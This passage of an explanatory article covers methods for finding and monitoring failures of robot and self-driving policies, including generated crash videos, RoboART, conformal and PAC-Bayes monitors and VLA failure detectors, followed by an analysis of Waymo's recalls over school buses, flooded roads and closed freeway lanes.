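| Ordinary driving from the same dashcam collection (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |

When Vista and GEM left out a crash, their videos most often showed the car leaving its given path, for instance by stopping. In others, the second vehicle kept pace with the car, sped away or vanished. Only the new model had trained on this dashcam collection, which could have given it an advantage. The second row suggests that the new model did not simply associate dashcam footage with crashes, although it was wrong more often than the older models on ordinary clips.

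The researchers then used the videos to choose between two possible paths for a car, using a formula that scored each video for safety, progress and comfort. They selected 200 benchmark scenes in which one path succeeded and the other failed. The average driving score was 0.783 when choosing with the new model, 0.637 with Vista, and 0.959 when always picking the better path.

They also recorded six trials in which a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed in front of a van, and compared the models' choices with what the van's human driver did. The new model matched the driver in 27 of 30 images from before the crossing and in all 30 from after it began. Vista matched the driver in all 30 images from before the crossing but in only 9 of the 30 from after it began, choosing to drive on in the other 21. The 60 images come from six low-speed crossings, and neither model controlled the van.

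The new model is better for finding dangerous actions than for estimating crash rates. It generates collisions in 8% of ordinary dashcam clips, and about 40% of the original clips in its training set show a crash, so counting its generated collisions would greatly exaggerate how often cars crash. Importance sampling could correct for this only if engineers knew how likely each scene was on the road and in the generator, and they can't get either probability from a text prompt that asks for an elephant.

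### Predicting failures from edited images

Engineers who only want to find a policy's weaknesses can sometimes do so without building a simulator. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that edits ordinary camera images to show a changed condition, then predicts how much the change will reduce the policy's success.

Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

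1. Engineers choose a factor to change, such as the lighting, and an image-editing model applies the change to ordinary images from the start of runs. A second model compares four edited versions and keeps the best, or none if all four are poor.
2. The policy's network converts each edited image into a list of numbers, its internal summary of the scene. A program measures how far this summary is from the most similar ones in the training data.
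3. The program flags an image as unusual if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
4. The predicted success rate under the changed condition is 1 minus the share of edited images flagged.

For a policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it flags 90% of images with a higher table, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%. The prediction assumes that the policy fails as often as the program flags images as unfamiliar. This assumption has to be tested, because a policy may cope well with an unfamiliar image or fail on a familiar one.

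Majumdar and colleagues tested it on two policies that picked up objects with a robot arm. Each policy had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations and succeeded about 65% of the time under ordinary conditions. The twelve factors were:

- red, green or blue lighting;
- a red, green or blue table surface;
- a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle on the table;
- a person standing close to the table;
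- a different table height.

The researchers then ran each policy at least 20 times under every factor, more than 500 runs in total on the physical robot. Changing the table height by a few centimetres reduced one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while having a person nearby made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted this contrast.

The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues describe this as roughly the noise to expect from about 20 runs. That is right for the first policy but understates the error for the second, because perfect predictions would differ from measurements from 20 runs by at most about nine points on average. The ranking of the factors was more reliable, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 between predicted and measured ranks (1 is a perfect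 match).

### Collecting data where the method predicts failure

A good ranking is enough to decide where to collect more data. For the first policy, RoboART predicted the worst results with blue lighting, a blue table and a changed table height. The researchers spent about an hour on each condition, recording about 100 new demonstrations, and then continued training the policy on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new.

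Success rates in the three conditions rose to between two and seven times their previous levels. They rose to between two and five times their previous levels under other lighting and table colours, which the new data did not cover. Performance under ordinary conditions also improved. The multiples are large partly because the policy's initial success rates were low, since a sevenfold increase is possible only from 14% or less.

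The experiment shows that the new demonstrations helped, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the conditions with RoboART. Measuring that would require training another policy on 300 new demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions. The improvement under other colours suggests that this policy might also have improved considerably.

RoboART depends on how realistic the edited images are. When the editing model changes the lighting, it doesn't move the shadows, and an object added to the overhead view may not match the one added to the wrist camera's view. The method also can't detect changes that leave the image the same, such as a heavier object. It would have missed the shifted mass in the box that Agia and colleagues' robot had to tuck into place.

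### What weighting cannot recover

Every estimated failure rate depends on the assumed deployment distribution, P. O'Kelly and colleagues state that the failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that engineers can estimate P from data.

Engineers can sometimes correct a wrong frequency without running new simulations. If city records show that barriers block 0.5% of trips instead of 0.1%, the company can raise the weight of each failure in the barrier example from 0.002 to 0.01, and the estimate rises from 0.02% to 0.1%.

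But no weight can correct for a situation that the simulator cannot produce, just as none could correct for night trips missing from daylight-only data. Suppose the company estimates a failure rate of one in a million within its simulator, but 0.1% of real trips involve something the simulator lacks, such as barrier tape. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from about one in a million, if the robot handles all of those trips, to about one in 1,000, if it fails on all of them. More simulated runs would make the simulator estimate more precise but would not narrow this range. The company needs to estimate how often real trips involve situations the simulator lacks, and then test what the robot does in them.

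Even with the right frequency for every situation, the estimate will be wrong if simulated tape is easier to see than real tape.

### When finding a failure is enough

A search can reveal a real defect even when nobody knows how often it will cause failures. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still find dangerous situations efficiently when P, the assumed probability distribution over situations, is inaccurate. If a simulated robot drives through barrier tape into a hole, the company can put up real tape and see whether the physical robot does the same. If it does, the company has found a defect, however rarely tape blocks the robot's path.

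This is enough when the repair is cheap, or when the harm is so serious that the company would repair the defect however rarely it is likely to occur. It is also enough to disprove a general claim, such as "the robot always stops at barrier tape." A company deciding where to collect demonstrations may need only a rough ranking of conditions, as in the RoboART experiment.

The search needs to find failures that the policy could have avoided. O'Kelly and colleagues note that other drivers can cause crashes whatever the policy does, so a search that rewards any crash may return many that the tested car could not have avoided. Such crashes reveal little about the policy. STRIVE, a program used in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, addresses this by generating both a dangerous movement by another road user and a path the car could take to avoid the conflict.

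If a search returns 50 defects and there is time to fix only five before release, the company needs to know at least roughly how often each defect would cause a failure, as well as how severe it would be. O'Kelly and colleagues criticise searches that look for any crash because they don't show how likely each crash is. A list of failures also can't show that a car is safer than a human driver, because that comparison depends on rates. If a search finds no failures, the policy may be safe in the conditions searched, or the search may have been too weak to find the failures there.

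## Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions during operation

A guarantee on a robot's failure rate holds only if the deployment distribution matches the training distribution or stays within an assumed distance of it. Once the robot is in use, its runs provide evidence of whether this condition still holds. Engineers can check whether the robot fails more often than the guarantee allows, or whether its camera images and actions look unlike those of earlier successful runs. Counting failures reveals changes that affect performance, but only after the robot has failed. Unusual images or actions can give a warning during a run, though they are often harmless.

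### More failures than the guarantee allows

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) starts from a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives an upper limit on the average failure rate in the training distribution. The paper's version applies to a single policy drawn from the posterior, because a robot in use runs only one. If that policy fails much more often than the bound allows, the new conditions are probably harder than the training conditions.

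Suppose the delivery robot has a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%, and it makes ten trips in a new district. If its failure rate there is exactly 10%, the binomial formula gives these probabilities:

| Failures in ten trips | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 26% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

A company that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm would raise the alarm at four failures but not at three. The bound has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 2.3%.

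This rule often misses a real change. If the failure rate in the new district is 30%, three times the limit, the robot has only a 35% chance of failing at least four times in ten trips. At a failure rate of 50%, the chance is 83%.

Farid and colleagues use a looser formula that also works for penalties between 0 and 1, such as one based on how close a drone comes to an obstacle. If the average penalty over n runs exceeds the bound by τ, then without a shift, the probability of a result at least this bad is at most e^(−2nτ²). Four failures in ten trips give τ = 0.3 and a probability of at most 17%, so this version would raise the alarm only if at least five of the ten trips failed.

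In their grasping experiment, a policy trained on 500 digital mugs was guaranteed to fail at most 10% of the time. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the test detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three on a physical arm. By their formula, three attempts are enough to detect a change only if all three fail. The test raised no alarm for new mugs in familiar positions. When the researchers spread the mugs over a wider area, the test raised an alarm at ranges of 0.4 and 0.5 metres in simulation, but only at 0.5 metres on the physical arm.

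In another experiment, a drone flew ten times in each of several conditions. The test detected wind of about 5 metres per second from a fan at its highest setting. The drone's policy received only depth images, which don't show wind, so a monitor that examined only the policy's output would have missed it. The test did not raise an alarm when the gaps between obstacles were smaller than in training, because the confidence that conditions were harder reached 81%, below the required 95%.

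The main advantage of the bound-violation test is that it rarely raises an alarm over harmless changes. In one simulated setting, rearranging the obstacles hardly changed the drone's average cost. Two standard detectors, which look for low confidence in a network's output, raised an alarm for 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, compared with 0.1% for the bound-violation test.

However, the test can't warn of a situation the robot meets only once. If the delivery robot rolls into an open trench the first time it encounters one, the company learns of the failure only afterward. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future work, so the robot would not have to fail first.

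Because the test monitors only the average, it can also miss a rare situation in which the robot always fails.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms to accumulate. If the failure rate stays at exactly 10% and the company applies the four-failure rule to 1,000 separate batches of ten trips, it should expect about 13 false alarms. Farid and colleagues designed their test for a single batch and left continuous monitoring to later research.

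### Setting an alarm threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction, which some planners use to set safety margins around moving people, can also set the threshold for an alarm during a run:

1. Engineers choose a score that measures how unusual the robot's inputs or actions are at each moment.
2. They record a set of successful runs, called the calibration runs, and note the highest score in each.
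3. They set the threshold high enough that a new successful run will exceed it with no more than a chosen probability.
4. During operation, the robot raises an alarm as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

With 19 successful trips, the company can set the threshold at their highest score. The next successful trip's score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is one in 20, or 5%.

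This argument requires the calibration and deployment trips to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 trips is equally likely. Independent trips from one distribution meet this condition. It fails if 19 trips in May are followed by one in a December snowstorm, because one could tell from the snow which trip came last.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, point out that measurements within a run are related in time, so they are not exchangeable. Using one score per run avoids this problem, as long as whole runs are exchangeable. In a long deployment, though, changing conditions, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors can violate even this weaker assumption.

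The false-alarm guarantee also depends on the number of calibration runs. With ten runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that a threshold can guarantee is one in 11, or 9%. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the company might have recorded, so the actual rate for a given set can be higher. With 19 runs, the threshold's actual false-alarm rate has a 14% chance of being above 10%.

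Even when the runs are exchangeable, this method limits false alarms on successful runs but not missed failures. If the score were a random number unrelated to what the robot is doing, the threshold would still give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the monitor would catch only 5% of failures. Limiting missed failures requires calibration data from failed runs, which can be dangerous to collect.

The limit on false alarms may not hold after a distribution shift. Snow, for example, could raise the monitor's score on every trip, including those the robot completes without difficulty. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that researchers normally calibrate without unfamiliar tasks, which aren't available at that stage. The threshold's guarantee therefore applies to familiar conditions, although the monitor is most useful in unfamiliar ones.

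### Two warning signs combined

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only if both the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is uncertain. FIPER needs no examples of failure.

One monitoring method measures unfamiliarity by comparing the outputs of two small networks that receive the policy's internal summary of the scene. The first network has fixed random weights. The second learns to reproduce the first network's output on successful runs, so the two outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar scenes.

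To measure uncertainty, the method samples many possible action sequences from the policy and calculates their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Entropy works better than variance here because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The variance is then high even if every sampled action clearly belongs to one of them. Both scores combine several recent time steps, so a single strange image is less likely to raise an alarm.

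Römer and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair into place. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each physical one. The test runs included ordinary and altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The table compares results for three kinds of threshold, averaged over the five tasks.

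| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Covered by the conformal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each time step | 91% | 35% | No |
| Conformal band that varies over time | 72% | 16% | Yes |
| Constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | Yes |

The threshold that catches the most failures has no guarantee. The conformal band's settings should allow false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, averaging 5.5%, but its actual rate was 16%, about three times that average. The altered conditions are one likely reason, because the guarantee doesn't cover them. The researchers also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and set the threshold, although the proof requires separate runs. Ten calibration runs are also too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%.

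Requiring both warning signs is a compromise. When either one alone could raise an alarm, the conformal band detected 98% of failures but also flagged 82% of successful runs.

### Detectors under a distribution shift

SAFE, an earlier detector for vision-language-action models (VLAs), uses a small network trained to predict failure from the VLA's internal activity. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with extra objects or reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. The paper tests the original and modified detectors under shifts such as clutter, different lighting and new objects.

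The main results use the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives averages over nine threshold settings.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
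| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four comparisons. But with π0 on the physical robot, both scored lower than a detector that raises an alarm in every run. Such a detector would be useless in practice, and it scores well only because many of the runs failed.

The study doesn't report separate detection and false-alarm rates before and after the shift, but the F1 scores allow a rough estimate of the detection rates afterwards. Raising an alarm on every run gave an F1 score of 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the physical π0 runs failed. At the setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, F1 was 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 for SAFECAST. SAFE must have caught roughly 9% to 16% of failures, and SAFECAST roughly 18% to 31%, depending on how many false alarms each raised.

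Adding more kinds of altered runs didn't reliably help. In simulation, detectors trained with varied lighting, table textures and sentence structures generally had lower F1 scores than the detector trained with only extra objects and simple rewording. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore exchangeability and may do worse under changes unlike those in its data.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison before and after a shift. Its detector, VLA-TuG, learns from failed runs in which people have marked when the failure began. Calibration then searches for a threshold that meets two targets with high confidence: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught before they begin.

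On familiar tasks, the detector met both targets every time calibration certified a threshold, while other detectors met them 57% to 71% of the time. On tasks absent from the calibration data, it met the false-alarm target 40% to 86% of the time, compared with 0% to 21% for the others. These percentages are not false-alarm rates, but the drop shows that a valid threshold can stop working when the tasks change.

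A detector's accuracy can also vary greatly between shifts. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made four slightly altered copies of a VLA and measured how much the copies' actions differed from one another and from those of the original. They set the detector's threshold on successful runs in the standard LIBERO tasks, then tested it on LIBERO-PRO. When objects were moved, its balanced accuracy was 90% on the Spatial tasks but only 61% on the Object tasks. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing scores 50%.

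Disagreement and uncertainty are useful signs only if they rise when the policy is wrong. Lee and Har note that VLAs can ignore an instruction and carry out a memorised movement with high confidence. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore combines a check for inconsistent actions with a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. This second check could catch a robot that keeps repeating a useless movement. But Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and detect errors only once they become visible.

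Some monitors can detect physical changes that a single image doesn't show. Ward and colleagues trained a world model on the images, movements and actions from normal runs. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the model's uncertainty was generally higher when the researchers reduced the block's friction. It was also higher when they changed the block's colour, which need not make the task physically harder.

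### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot can then do something safer than continuing. Farid and colleagues suggest switching to a very cautious policy, stopping work, or collecting data in the new conditions and retraining. Römer and colleagues also suggest asking a person to demonstrate the task.

Podolinsky and colleagues also consider handing control to an expert model or steering the VLA by changing its internal activity. VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, so the correction can address the cause. They report that steering after an alarm improved task success.

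Stopping is often the simplest response to unfamiliar conditions, and it usually works for a robot arm above a laboratory table. Elsewhere, stopping can create a new danger. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road is in the path of traffic, and one that stops on a narrow pavement may force a wheelchair user into the road. A drone has to keep hovering, which drains its battery, or find a clear place to land.

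The right response therefore depends on where the robot is when the monitor raises an alarm. Before a crossing, the delivery robot can wait at the kerb. If it is already halfway across, continuing slowly to the other side may be safer. Engineers have to prepare these responses and test them in difficult conditions too, because if fog has made the camera unreliable, a cautious policy that uses the same camera may also fail.

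A robot that calls a remote operator needs a safe automatic response while it waits for help. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time.

The number of false alarms determines which responses to an alarm are practical. Suppose the robots make 1,000 trips a day and 1% of them would fail. At the rates in FIPER's tests, the threshold without a guarantee would catch about nine of the ten failures and raise about 350 false alarms, while the conformal band would catch about seven and raise about 160. In both cases, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be genuine. The company could accept this if each alarm only slowed the robot for a few seconds, but operators who had to deal with every alarm might start to dismiss them.

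A shift can also affect the whole fleet at once. If snow makes every robot's camera images unfamiliar, hundreds of robots may call for help within minutes, and there may be too few operators to answer them all, even if there are enough on ordinary days. The company needs a response that works without an operator, such as having the robots return to the depot before the snow gets deeper.

Alarms can also show where to collect more data. Rajaprakash and colleagues propose having alarms prompt human corrections, which engineers could then use to retrain both the policy and the detector. Retraining changes the policy's actions and its internal activity, so the old threshold may no longer be valid. The company would have to record new successful runs and recalibrate the monitor.

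## Driverless cars in service

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis on public roads at a scale no laboratory matches. Its cars make more than half a million trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The 2024 experiments on robot arms that pour water and place a computer mouse took 15,000 runs, and Waymo's fleet makes that many trips in about five hours.

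Waymo also has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which publishes the reports. The reports give Waymo's own account of how and why particular failures happened and what the company changed.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, repeats the figure but doesn't give the miles driven or the human benchmark, both of which are needed to interpret it.

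A 95% reduction means one serious crash for every 20 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the benchmark predicted 20 crashes and the cars had one, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from 72% to more than 99%. If it predicted 200 and the cars had 10, the interval would run from 91% to 98%. Either result would be strong evidence that the cars crash less often than the benchmark predicts, so the more serious doubt is whether the benchmark is accurate.

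A fair benchmark uses human drivers on the same roads in the same conditions. Waymo keeps its cars away from faster roads when flooding is likely, so a human crash rate that includes driving in storms would make the cars look better than they are. Drivers also don't report every minor crash to the police, which makes the human rate too low and the cars look worse by comparison. Underreporting matters less for serious crashes. The comparison also comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the result.

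*Los Angeles Times* reporters did their own analysis of federal data and write in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles. If the rate fell in Los Angeles too, the cars there must have driven more than three times as far as the year before. A falling rate means Waymo's cars crash less often per mile than they used to, but it doesn't show whether they crash less often than human drivers.

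### Stopped school buses

In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars broke this rule by stopping or slowing for the bus, then driving on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The company says a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. Waymo says the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

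Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy. Waymo owns the cars and can send them new software, so no customer has to return one.

Austin officials pointed to at least three more violations after the update, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The city's school district documented 19 in all. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cited that number in a message to Waymo and asked whether the company had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

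NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. Engineers often plan to hand doubtful cases to a person, and in this incident the person made the mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car prompted a remote assistant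 in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it.

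The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to their maps, as a temporary remedy while it worked on a final one. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports.

Such restrictions change the deployment distribution but not the policy, so a storm that the weather controls miss is as dangerous as before.

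### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began using freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first recall for closed lanes. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone, and five did the same on 19 April. The cars had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures.

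On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. Waymo says the software may have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. All the driverless cars had it by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to freeways to July, but according to Waymo's filing it began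 on 25 June.

The entries resumed in the autumn. Rivers reports that Waymo's filing for a second recall, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites the same filing as saying that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days after that update, the three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

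By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was concerned about two other incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and on 6 November another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other cities.

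On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy for how the cars handle closed lanes. In the meantime it kept them off freeways, as it had kept them away from roads likely to flood.

The other recall, 26E087, concerns people who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the 8 May crash that led to it. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

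The table lists the cases in which failures followed a remedy or a temporary restriction.

| Situation | What Waymo changed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | New software, 5–17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified |
| Flooded roads | Restrictions by weather and place, from 20 April 2026 | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |
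| Closed freeway lanes | Restrictions and operational measures after 20 April 2026 | Seven entries on 18 May |
| Closed freeway lanes | New software, 16–29 June 2026 | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| Closed freeway lanes | New software, 6 November 2026 | Three entries on 9 November |

### How far distribution shift explains the failures

Waymo's training data may have contained too few examples of closed lanes and deep water, since both are uncommon. Waymo doesn't publish the data, so outsiders can't count the closures in it or see what they looked like.

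The deployment distribution certainly changed. Waymo began carrying customers on freeways in November 2025, then in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin in September, and each step brought new ramps, signs and arrangements of cones. The missed signs in Phoenix fit the distribution-shift explanation best, because the cars failed to recognise what was in front of them. Even so, closure signs could have been common in training, but the ones in Phoenix may have been too small or too badly lit for the cars to read.

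The other failures fit this explanation less well. In San Antonio, the car detected the water and still drove on. Waymo attributes the entries of 18 May to both wrong priorities and failed recognition but doesn't separate the two, so we can't tell how many of the seven cars had recognised the closure. In the hand-signal case, the car had already obeyed the officer and went wrong when it could no longer see him, so more training pictures of police officers wouldn't obviously help.

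The school-bus defect is the clearest evidence against a simple shift in the environment, since Waymo traces it to a change in its own software. The timing leaves some room for doubt, because Waymo sent the release to most of the fleet in mid-September, a few weeks into the school year, when the cars were also meeting far more school buses than in July. But school buses had been on the roads the previous spring too, and Waymo's engineers linked the behaviour to a specific change in the prediction method.

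These cases also show that a driverless car is more than a single learned policy. Waymo's reports mention prediction, priorities between hazards, maps, weather controls and remote assistants. Any of these can fail while the others work, and a change to one can disrupt another. When engineers changed the predictions, the software that decides whether the car is in the way received different inputs, although the streets were the same. This is a kind of distribution shift inside the car, and more recordings of school buses could have revealed it only if engineers had run the new software on them.

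Wrong priorities can also come from a gap in the training data. Software may learn to weigh hazards badly if its training set contains few cases where avoiding one hazard means entering a closed lane. If engineers set the weights by hand, the fault is an ordinary design error.

Waymo could separate these explanations with a fairly simple experiment. It could test the software that was running on 18 May in two groups of simulated closures, one with layouts that were common in the training data and one with layouts that were absent from it. If the cars entered the second group much more often, scarce data would be a plausible cause. If they entered both about equally often, engineers would have to look for another cause.

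### Failures per closed lane

Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. At half a million trips a week, its cars made about 2.9 million trips in that time, or roughly 260,000 trips per incident. This rate depends on both the chance that a trip meets a closed freeway lane and the chance that the car then enters it. A low rate could mean that the cars handle closures well or that they rarely meet one.

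Separating the two requires knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered, which Waymo's published counts don't include. The table shows how much the answer depends on that number, using assumed frequencies in the first column.

| Trips that meet a closed freeway lane | Closed lanes met in 40 days | Share of them that the cars entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28,600 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,860 | 0.4% |
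| 1 in 10,000 | 286 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 29 | 38% |

The same 11 incidents could therefore come from cars that almost always avoid closed lanes or from cars that enter more than a third of them.

Waymo has much of the information needed to work out how often its cars fail at road closures, but the cars' own logs may not be enough. A car that fails to recognise a closure won't record that it met one, so counting only recognised closures would omit some failures and understate the failure rate. Waymo could get a better count by comparing its cars' routes with road authorities' schedules of planned closures and checking recordings by hand for unplanned ones.

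The missing denominator also makes it hard to judge whether the June remedy helped. Waymo's first freeway filing describes 13 entries in about six months of freeway service, and the second lists 11 incidents within the four and a half months after the cars returned. The weekly rates are similar, but freeway service had expanded in the meantime, and the first filing also mentions "other events" without counting them. The cars may have become better at avoiding closures while encountering more of them.

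The public count of failures involving school buses is incomplete. NHTSA marks the total in its November document as confidential (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*). The public figures also measure different things. Waymo's figure of 12 covers citations over about seven weeks, Austin's 19 covers violations the school district documented, and Atlanta's schools recorded six more.

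The update didn't end the incidents, since most came after it, but it may have made them less frequent, because the period after it was longer than the period before. Waymo's first known case came eight weeks before the update was complete, and nearly 15 more weeks passed before March, when Waymo says the citations stopped. Even if every later incident occurred in those 15 weeks, the weekly number could have fallen by about 45% and most incidents would still have come after the update. The end of the citations is also weak evidence that the cars stopped passing school buses illegally, because the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

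Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as several did in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per bus encountered for both human drivers and Waymo's cars.

### Several cars in one closure

The two freeway recalls cover 24 incidents. If the three cars of 5 November are among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November, 19 of the 24 incidents occurred on five days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November.

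Driverless cars that reach the same lane closure within a few hours of each other encounter a very similar scene, with the cones in the same places and perhaps the same sign missing or hard to see. The cars also run much the same software, so if the first one enters the closed lane, the next probably will too. Human drivers would vary more, since one may be tired while another has driven past the roadworks all week. But they aren't fully independent, because an unsure driver often follows the car in front.

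This can be expressed as an effective number of observations. If n cars meet the same closure and the correlation between any two cars' results is ρ, the group provides about as much information about the overall failure rate as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent cars. For seven cars, this is 7 if ρ is 0, 1.75 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.1 if ρ is 0.9. When the correlation is high, seven entries into one closure may therefore provide little more evidence about closures in general than a single entry.

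Applying the formula requires knowing which cars met the same closure, and this isn't clear from the public accounts. Waymo doesn't say whether the seven cars of 18 May entered one construction zone or several. CBS News describes the entries by three cars near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, as a single incident, while Chen writes that they happened on separate occasions. If Chen is right, they could be three observations rather than close to one.

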